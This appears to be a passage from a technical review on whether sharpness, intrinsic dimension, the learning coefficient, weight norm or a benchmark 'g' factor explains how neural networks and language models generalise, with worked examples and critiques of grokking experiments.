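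They found neither in any of their main settings. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions and then trained further on ImageNet, flatter networks did worse on drawings and other unusual images. Fifty copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed had errors from 45% to 95% on one test, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

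They then trained 200 smaller ResNet image networks on CIFAR-10, in conditions closer to those of the earlier studies. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks that shared the same data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and the same use of mixup (blending pairs of images). Across all 200 networks, however, $\tau$ was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another.

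A made-up example with six networks shows how this happens.

| Network | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 1 | 10% |
| B | no | 2 | 11% |
| C | no | 3 | 12% |
| D | yes | 4 | 5% |
| E | yes | 5 | 6% |
| F | yes | 6 | 7% |

Within each group the sharper network always has the higher error, so $\tau$ is 1. Of the 15 pairs in the whole table, the six within a group fit this pattern and the nine across groups all break it, so the pooled $\tau$ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. If the augmented networks had sharpness 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 instead, one of the nine pairs across groups would fit and the pooled $\tau$ would be −0.07. With sharpness 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every pair would fit and it would be 1. The pooled $\tau$ therefore depends on how far augmentation shifts sharpness, even though the relation within each group never changes.

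A developer who always uses the same augmentation could still use sharpness to choose among the six networks, but nobody could use it alone to choose between C and D. The correlation within a group doesn't establish a cause, since the networks in a group differ in other ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially within groups. A high learning rate helps when a ResNet learns from scratch but does harm when it erases useful features from a pretrained model such as CLIP. The sign of the correlation may therefore depend on whether a high learning rate helps or harms the network.

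The right version of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple network that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. With a suitable scaling, its average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest one. A low sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, and a low maximum is a good sign when they all matter about equally. In 200 such networks trained on a task where 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, the average version reached a $\tau$ of about 0.8, and the two versions sometimes ranked the networks in opposite orders.

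### A bound that uses sharpness and norm together

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, combine two quantities in one guarantee. They study transformers that learn a rule on strings of bits, such as whether certain positions contain an even number of ones. They first build by hand a small transformer that follows the rule and calculate limits on its sharpness, $S$, and its squared weight norm, $N$. They then assume that the trained network fits its training data and is no sharper and no larger than the hand-built one. The expected loss on unseen data, after adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to the trained weights, is then at most

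$$\sigma^2 S + 2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\left(\frac{N}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $m$ is the number of training examples and $\Sigma$ describes how much the loss varies between inputs. More noise makes the sharpness term larger and the norm term smaller, so the best guarantee balances the two.

Lintilhac and Shaikh argue that norm and sharpness together resist rescaling better than sharpness alone, because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. But in the two-weight network the curvature and the norm rise and fall together, and the paper shows that rescaling the hand-built transformer can lower both. Their assumption about the trained network is also unproved, though in their experiments trained networks had a norm and sharpness roughly a hundred times lower than those of the hand-built transformer.

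For a rule made of ten two-bit checks on strings of 20 bits, the bound is useful from 8,192 training examples if researchers estimate one of its terms by measurement. The version derived entirely by proof needs about two billion. Both versions apply only to rules on bits. Bounds of this kind guarantee that small, flat solutions generalise, but sharp or large solutions may generalise too.

### Intrinsic dimension

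Some recent work counts how many trainable weights a solution needs instead of measuring the shape of the loss. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable weights that lets a model reach a set accuracy on its training task. They froze two small open models from Google, Gemma-3 1B and 4B, attached add-on sets of weights in 20 or 30 different sizes, and trained each set. The training data were school mathematics problems with solutions in 14 formats, including bare answers, short explanations, explanations padded with irrelevant steps, and executable Python programs.

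Formats with a lower intrinsic dimension gave higher accuracy on six sets of new problems. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.75 for the 1B model and 0.93 for the 4B model. The 4B model needed 1.5 million trainable weights for the Python format and reached 46% accuracy, while for bare answers it needed 5.2 billion and reached 7%. The best rival predictor was how improbable the solutions were under the untrained model, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.82. Solution length had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.31. With other accuracy thresholds, the correlations for intrinsic dimension stayed between 0.72 and 0.94.

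Much of the 0.93 correlation comes from the contrast between good formats and very poor ones. Among the seven most accurate formats, the reported figures give a correlation of only about 0.5, although seven points allow only a rough estimate. In the 1B model, five formats have the same intrinsic dimension, 7.34 million, but their accuracy ranges from 5.4% to 11.2%. Intrinsic dimension is also calculated from training accuracy, so it is closely related to the accuracy it is used to predict, and a format that is hard to learn will tend to score badly on both.

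The strongest support comes from puzzles about rotated cubes, number sequences and counting rectangles, where bare answers had the lowest intrinsic dimension and the best accuracy. Ranking the four tested formats from lowest to highest dimension correctly ordered them from most to least accurate, while ranking them by length or surprise gave the reverse order. Prasad and colleagues also replaced half of the short explanations with incorrect ones. The intrinsic dimension rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion and accuracy fell from 33% to 21%, but wrong solutions could lower accuracy by themselves, so this does not show that changing the dimension changes accuracy.

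Other researchers use the same name for the number of independent directions a cloud of activations spreads over, and they often read a higher value as greater complexity. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns scored higher than prepositions at almost every layer of the open model Qwen3-8B. But their sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions scored higher.

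The cause is the estimator, which compares each activation's distances to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and to a closer one. Activations for the same word are usually close together. If each word occurs more than $k$ times, the neighbours are mostly activations for the same word, and the estimate measures how that word varies with context. If each occurs only a few times, the neighbours are activations for other words, and the estimate measures the spread of the vocabulary. With 10,000 samples and $k$ = 128, the change begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 different words. Osman and colleagues found the predicted change in eight language models. Two sets of texts can therefore appear to differ in complexity only because their vocabularies differ, just as augmentation created the pooled trend among the six networks.

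### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a measure of how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can move away from it with little or no rise in loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

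$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number with a smaller effect. With one weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$, the permitted weights run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Their total length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. For the flatter loss $w^4$ it is 1/4. Each further weight that raises the loss in the ordinary way adds 1/2, and a weight with no effect adds nothing, so $2\lambda$ acts as a count of the weights that matter.

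In the two-weight network, the loss stays at zero along a curve and rises on either side of it, which gives $\lambda$ = 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The curvature is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second, but this difference changes only the constant $c$.

Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect the coefficient to matter. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all weight settings. If two regions fit the training data equally well, its belief shifts toward the one with the lower $\lambda$ as data accumulate. Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, and nobody has fully established how far the result applies to it.

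For a large network, researchers can only estimate the learning coefficient. They take noisy steps around the solution, average the loss at the points they visit, and convert the average increase in loss into an estimate. The estimate depends on settings such as how far the steps may move from the solution. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested the estimator on polynomial fits, where theory gives the exact value, and got lower values than expected. The paper attributes this to the limited range of inputs, which makes some of the polynomial's coefficients hard to tell apart, but an estimator that systematically underestimates would produce the same pattern.

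Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the estimates by compressing several Pythia language models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated coefficient needed more distinct values, and over a large part of training a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. The points on each line are stages in the training of one model, and both quantities rise during training, so part of the fit may reflect this shared growth. The study predicts how far a model can be compressed, not how well it performs on unseen data.

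*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the coefficient with generalisation in small two-layer networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. These networks first memorise the training examples and only much later succeed on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. The average curvature of the loss followed the same pattern until the networks had generalised, but then rose again while the coefficient kept falling and accuracy stayed the same.

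The coefficient was not directly comparable across networks of different sizes. Cullen and colleagues found that its final value grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. Their formula for a solution that generalises is $\lambda = K(3p-1)/2$, where $K$ is the number of hidden units and $p$ is the divisor. With $p = 53$, it gives 40,448 for 512 units and 80,896 for 1,024.

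The paper's formulas do not establish that generalising solutions have the lower coefficient. For the early stage, when only the output weights have adjusted, they give at most $pK/2$, or 27,136 for 1,024 units, which is below the value for the generalising solution. The two values are not directly comparable, because the early-stage formula treats the other weights as fixed. A trained network that uses fewer distinct units would also have a lower coefficient than the formula for the generalising solution gives. The evidence that the coefficient falls therefore comes from the training runs, which compare each network only with its own earlier states.

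## Training experiments that control the weight norm

Changing one quantity during training while keeping everything else the same is a stronger test than comparing finished networks. Researchers have run many such tests on the weight norm in studies of grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples later starts to succeed on new ones. The norm often falls around the time when this happens, and some researchers have proposed that the fall makes the network generalise.

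### The modular-addition task

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic. Most later studies use modular addition, which Cullen and colleagues used with a divisor of 53. The inputs are two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, both smaller than the divisor $p$, and the answer is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 97$, the inputs 60 and 50 give 13, because 110 = 97 + 13. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, so a researcher can train on some of them and test on all the others.

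Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network on 20% of these pairs. By step 1,000 it answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near 20% for thousands of steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000. Like most grokking experiments, this one used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step and so pushes the norm down.

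### Does the falling norm cause generalisation?

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that a network generalises when its weight norm reaches a particular range. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss, measured on unseen examples, was U-shaped and lowest near some norm $w_c$. A network with a norm well above $w_c$ could therefore fit its training data and still fail on new data.

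If a network starts above $w_c$, it quickly fits the training examples. The training loss is then almost flat, so weight decay is the main thing still moving the weights. If weight decay removes a fraction $\gamma$ of the norm at each step, the norm after $t$ steps and the time needed to reach $w_c$ are

$$w(t) \approx w_0\, e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting norm. From twice $w_c$, a decay of 0.1% per step takes about 693 steps and a decay of 0.05% takes about 1,386.

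Liu and colleagues confirmed this relation in a small transformer learning modular addition, where the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly a hundredfold range. They also nearly removed the delay by starting the transformer at 0.8 times its usual weight norm and holding the norm there, which made accuracy on training and test pairs rise together. They created delays on ordinary tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, by enlarging the starting weights and using few training examples.

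The handwritten-digit example is weak evidence, however. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Two Speeds of Learning*, regularly fitting a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer. These classifiers' accuracy fell before the delayed improvement began, so training was destroying useful information in the layer. The network ended at only about 80% accuracy. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the damage and the delay disappeared. Liu and colleagues would also expect no delay in that case, so the result doesn't contradict them, but the delay they produced seems to come from an unusual training setup.

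Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give almost the opposite account of cause and effect. They suppose that the network can contain two kinds of circuit (internal mechanisms that produce answers), one that memorises the training pairs and one that applies a general rule. Training favours confident answers, which require large logits and therefore large weights, while weight decay penalises large weights. So the network gradually comes to rely on the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.

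Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to give confident answers on 1,000 training pairs and 40 on 2,000 pairs, because it has more to store. A circuit that applies the rule might need a norm of 30 however many pairs there are. The rule then needs a smaller norm than memorising with 2,000 pairs, but not with 1,000. If the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, then with 2,000 pairs it will memorise first and switch later, and the switch will make its norm fall.

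Varma and colleagues tested several consequences of this idea on one-layer transformers with $p = 113$:

- To measure the cost of memorising, they gave the training pairs random answers, so that no rule existed. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of pairs. In networks that had learned the real rule, it did not.
- They took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on a small subset of the pairs. Below a critical number of pairs, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. They call this "ungrokking".
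- They trained 200 networks near the critical number, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six settled at a middling test accuracy, which they call "semi-grokking".

The ungrokking results are difficult to explain by the norm alone. Whether the network kept the rule depended on the number of training pairs, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, although stronger weight decay generally produces a smaller norm. Varma and colleagues also predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it, which supports their theory more strongly than explaining known results would. But the theory depends on weight decay, and they acknowledge that it is incomplete because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits.

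### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. They found the same on a polynomial task with plain gradient descent. Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm, which refutes the claim that a falling norm is its sole cause.

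They propose that the delay depends on when a network starts to change its features, the patterns that its hidden units respond to. Early in training, a network with starting weights $w_0$ may behave almost like a linear model:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Researchers call a network in this state "lazy". It fits the training data by recombining its random initial features, and on tasks like modular addition those features don't generalise. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant prolongs the lazy state, because very small weight changes are then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay on the polynomial task by raising this constant, and eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer by adjusting it. Large starting weights also make a network lazy, so the norm may have affected Liu and colleagues' networks by making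 them lazy.

The change from lazy learning to feature learning is less abrupt than this suggests. Chou and colleagues measured how easily a network's activations could be separated by their correct answers. In their arithmetic, permutation and parity tasks, roughly 5% to 50% of the total improvement in this separability on test examples came before test accuracy started to rise.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm. They trained one transformer until it generalised on modular arithmetic with $p = 113$, then trained a second with $p = 107$ to imitate the first one's outputs and to fit the correct answers. The second transformer generalised even with only 20% of the possible pairs, whereas a network with no teacher and no weight decay failed to generalise in 15,000 steps with 30% of the pairs. The teacher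 had already learned the operation, so it may have given the student information that other networks have to learn from the data. The result is an exception to the falling-norm account, but Kumar and colleagues' networks are a clearer exception because they had no teacher.

Other experiments suggest that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their size. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network until it generalised, deleted its smallest weights (60% of them by default), reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The pruned network generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data. A full network with the same starting norm generalised no faster than usual, nor did equally sparse networks from other pruning methods. Networks pruned before the original had generalised did not fully generalise. The pattern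 of connections came from a network that had already found the rule, so this experiment also gives the second run part of the solution.

Tan and Huang (2023) observe in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* that the weight norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, so its decline is a poor indicator of when grokking will happen. They also prove a lower bound on test accuracy that rises as the norm falls, and conclude that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. But the bound depends on the squared norm multiplied by the sharpness, so a rise in sharpness could cancel the benefit. The bound also assumes that test examples lie close to training examples, which suits images better than modular addition, where changing either number by one changes the answer.

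The norm might also matter only because it changes how far each training step moves the network. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this the effective learning rate. In a network whose outputs don't change when all its weights grow by the same factor, it equals

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \text{ for Adam,}$$

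where $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ the weight norm. With Adam, halving the norm has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Lyle and colleagues kept the norm fixed and raised the learning rate instead, and report that this could trigger grokking at any point in training. They consider it unresolved whether a small norm produces generalisation or follows from it. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) goes further and treats the norm as just one measure of a solution's complexity, since grokking also occurs in other kinds of model.

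### A nearly constant norm at the moment of grokking

Manir and Rupa defend the idea of a threshold. They recorded the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights, when each network first passed 99% test accuracy. Across five networks with 512 units per layer, this value averaged 0.0219 with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The five included ordinary networks and transformers, trained with different optimisers and strengths of weight decay. A sixth network, with 256 units per layer, grokked at 0.0695, so any threshold depends on the network's width.

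In one comparison, Manir and Rupa varied the activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each hidden unit. A network using ReLU, the $\max(0, z)$ function, grokked at a norm of 0.0219 after 180,000 steps. A network using GELU, a smoother function, grokked at 0.0225 after 26,000 steps. They conclude that the activation function sets how fast the norm falls but not the norm at which the network generalises. However, the GELU network had twice as much weight decay. With equal weight decay, GELU grokked at 0.0236 after 54,000 steps, so ReLU took 3.3 times as many steps rather than 6.9 times. The norms are still similar, but each network was run only once, and the five values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254.

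Even if the weight norm were always the same when a network finished learning the rule, that would only be a correlation. Weight decay might bring the norm to that value at about that time without the norm affecting the learning. Testing whether the norm has an effect requires holding it at a different value during training.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, ran such an experiment on a two-layer network with $p = 59$. They first let the network train freely and found that it grokked at a norm of about 55. This norm varied by only 1–2% when they changed the share of pairs used for training from 30% to 65%, but it depended on weight decay and $p$. They call it the critical norm and write $\rho$ for a network's norm divided by it.

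They then trained the network again from the same starting weights on the same pairs. Once it had memorised them, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step so that $\rho$ stayed at a chosen value. This procedure, called clamping, fixes the overall size of the weights but lets their proportions change. The table gives the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90%, over 16 runs for each combination of norm and learning rate.

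| ρ | Norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at all four norms, so it did not need to reach the critical one. But a higher norm made it wait much longer. Truong and colleagues summarise the delay with the formula

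$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

Raising $\rho$ from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies the delay by $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1. The formula fits the measured delays well, but Truong and colleagues have not derived 7.5 from a theory of how the network learns.

They report that the norm changed the grokking time about 19-fold. This is correct for a learning rate of 0.001 (27,925 / 1,492 = 18.7), but the ratio is between 25 and 29 at the other three rates. The formula gives $e^{7.5 \times 0.45}$, or about 29, for the same range of $\rho$, because it overestimates the delay at the highest norm. At 0.001, raising $\rho$ from 1.15 to 1.30 doubled the delay, while the formula would triple it. A few runs at $\rho = 1.30$ had also not grokked when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so the reported medians are slightly too low. Longer runs confirmed that the delay grows more slowly at high norms.

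This delay could explain part of Liu and colleagues' U-shaped curve. In their simplest experiment they trained each network for 100,000 steps and treated the result as final. Some networks that seemed unable to generalise at a high norm might have done so with more training. In an earlier report, Truong and colleagues had stopped training too early, after 20,000 steps, and concluded that holding the norm at $\rho = 1.30$ prevented grokking.

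They ran several controls to check that the norm was responsible:

- Rescaling the weights after every step might itself disturb training. With $\rho$ held at 1.00, however, the network grokked at about the same time as one trained freely.
- Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them had little effect. Across values of $\rho$ from 0.70 to 1.30, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal, because training soon brought the norm back.
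- Clamping the norm low might be just another form of strong weight decay. Networks trained freely with strong weight decay did reach similar norms and grokked about as quickly, so Truong and colleagues don't claim a separate effect for low norms.

The second of these results weakens Minegishi and colleagues' comparison, which matched the norms of the sparse and full networks only at the start of training. If the norms soon drifted apart, the experiment didn't test what happens at equal norms.

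Truong and colleagues claim that no amount of weight decay could produce the slow, high-norm states they created by clamping. Their data cast doubt on this. With weight decay of 0.3, a freely trained network grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as in the clamped runs at $\rho = 1.15$. They based the claim on a comparison that only included weight decay of 1 or more.

The table can also be used to test whether the effective learning rate explains the delays. Truong and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, so the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the norm. At $\rho = 0.85$ and a learning rate of 0.001, this is 0.001 / 46.4, or about 0.000022. At $\rho = 1.30$ and a learning rate of 0.002, it is higher, about 0.000028, yet the network took 15 times as long to grok. The effective learning rate therefore cannot explain the delays by itself. This doesn't refute Lyle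 and colleagues, because their formula is exact only for networks where the overall size of the weights has no effect on the output, and in Truong and colleagues' network it does.

Clamping did not always lead to grokking. In a separate set of experiments, with the smallest task ($p = 31$) and $\rho = 0.85$, the network memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within the available steps. For the four larger values of $p$, from 41 to 71, the number in the exponent fell gradually from 7.9 to 7.1. Truong and colleagues attribute this to random variation because the uncertainty ranges overlap, but four task sizes are too few to rule out a real trend.

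The experiments also covered sparse parity, where the network receives a string of bits and must predict whether a few hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The weight norm at grokking varied by only 3% across a fourfold range of learning rates, but it changed with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay.

### Why layer normalisation weakens the result

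Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's entries and divides by their spread. The activation (1, 3) has mean 2 and spread 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). Doubling the weights that produced it gives (2, 6), which has mean 4 and spread 2 and so also becomes (−1, 1). The norm of those weights can therefore change a great deal without affecting the output, as with the rescalings discussed earlier. Most large language models use layer normalisation or a close variant.

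Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation and found no stable total norm at grokking. Only the last matrix, which turns the final activation into logits, had a nearly constant norm, because no normalisation follows it. Clamping that matrix above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and clamping an earlier part of the network had a comparable effect. When they removed layer normalisation, the delay again grew exponentially with $\rho$, more steeply than before, with an exponent of about 15. Raising $\rho$ from 1.0 to 1.1 in that network multiplies the delay by about 4.7.

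This may explain the spread in Manir and Rupa's measurements. Their transformers, which used layer normalisation, had the highest and lowest norms of the five wide networks, 0.0254 and 0.0160. The three networks without layer normalisation all had norms between 0.0219 and 0.0236. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a large language model's total weight norm controls when it generalises. Researchers would need to find the weights whose size still affects the output, and nobody has shown that the norm of those weights has a comparable effect in a model of that scale.

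### The norm and what the network learns

In small networks without layer normalisation, the weight norm controls when grokking happens. But it can't account for the ability itself. With $\rho$ clamped at 1.15, the same network first fails on unseen pairs and later answers them correctly. The norm is identical in both states, so the difference must lie in how the weights are arranged.

Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task represents each number as a position on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. With $p = 97$, the number 60 is 60/97 of a full turn and 50 is 50/97. Their sum is 110/97 turns, which ends at the same point as 13/97. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 96 go round the circle.

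Truong and colleagues saw these circular patterns strengthen while the norm fell in free training. They did not manipulate the patterns directly, and they acknowledge that this timing does not show that the norm organises them. Minegishi and colleagues did change the structure of a network that had memorised its training data. They searched only for which connections to keep, without changing the weight values, and the resulting network generalised.

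The networks Manir and Rupa examined all learned circular patterns, but with different frequencies. The GELU network used mainly frequencies 6, 12, 21, 37 and 46, the ReLU network 6, 7, 11, 16 and 21, and the transformer 0, 16, 29, 32 and 34. The five strongest frequencies accounted for about 75% of the pattern in the GELU and ReLU networks and 98.5% in the transformer.

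## One factor behind benchmark scores

Another candidate for a single-quantity explanation comes from language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so one number per model reproduces most of the differences in their scores. Some researchers take this number as a sign of one general ability. But unlike the weight norm, which is measured inside a network, this number is calculated from scores alone, so it doesn't show whether anything inside the models corresponds to it.

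### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose researchers have tested a hundred models on twelve benchmarks. They rescale each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to the twelfth. Each component's variance is its eigenvalue, and the twelve eigenvalues add to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 9 means the first component accounts for 75% of the total variance.

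If all $k$ benchmarks correlate with each other at the same positive value $r$, the first component's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair of twelve benchmarks correlates at 0.73, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in standardized scores. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, it explains 8%. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. When every pair correlates at 0.5, the share is 75% for two benchmarks and 54% for twelve, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

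Factor analysis is a related method. It writes model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ as

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's value on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores follow the factor), and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that benchmark. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The equation looks like a causal claim in which $g$ produces the scores, but a good fit only requires the correlations to have this pattern.

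Researchers often choose the number of factors by running parallel analysis, the comparison with shuffled data that Karasan examined, on the table of scores.

### How large the factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with public scores for 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found one dominant factor. Every later study in the table also found one. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the same company's leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and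 Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores mainly from developers' reports. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creative tasks, in six domains.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |

The share for human test-takers is usually between 40% and 60%. The higher share for language models doesn't mean that their intelligence is more unified, because the samples include weak old models and strong new ones, which rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released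 since December 2024.

*AGC-Bench* calls its factor creativity because its tests involve creative tasks. The factor persisted after the researchers controlled for general capability, but the name is their interpretation, since the statistics alone could not have supplied it.

Krakauer also followed the share over time, on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

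| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins when reasoning models arrive, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models opened a second dimension of ability, but accepts that the group of four is too small for a statistical test. Four models cannot establish the claim, because chance correlations are large in such small samples. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would account for a little over 60% of the variance on average.

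A more reliable comparison adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, and uses seven models from each of the two middle periods. The share fell from 92% to 77%, but before reasoning models arrived. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers beginning to specialise instead of all building ever larger models. Saturation could also have contributed, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink, and noise accounts for more of the remaining variation. The tests show that each period has a dominant component, but not that the two shares differ by more than chance.

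### Spearman, Thomson and mutualism

Psychologists have argued for a century about what a general factor means. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed one underlying quantity, $g$, which he described as a kind of mental energy. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of $g$. Psychometric $g$ is the first component of a set of test scores, and nobody disputes that it exists. Psychological $g$ is a single capacity that causes the scores to correlate, and several theories that accept psychometric $g$ deny that this capacity exists.

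Godfrey Thomson offered one such theory in 1916. Suppose people have 100 separate abilities, each independent of the others, and a test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. Six tests each draw on 50 abilities chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their correlation is about

$$r = \frac{25}{50} = 0.5$$

The overlap between two tests varies by chance, mostly between 20 and 30 abilities, so the correlations are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The first component's share of the variance is about $(1 + 5 \times 0.5)/6$, or 58%, which is within the usual range for human tests. But the correlations have no common cause. The chance that all six tests use a given ability is $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64, so only one or two of the 100 abilities enter every test. The first component is close to a total of all the abilities, with more weight on those that more tests use.

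The same arithmetic reproduces the figures for language models. If each benchmark draws on a random 73 of the 100 abilities, two benchmarks have about 53 abilities in common and correlate at about 0.73. The first component of twelve such benchmarks explains about 75% of the variance, so a large first component is not evidence against Thomson's account.

Defenders of psychological $g$ point out that different sets of tests give almost the same factor, with correlations above 0.95 in human studies. Thomson's model predicts this too. If each test draws on a random half of the same 100 abilities, the average scores on two sets of 20 tests correlate at about 0.95, because each average closely tracks the total of all the abilities.

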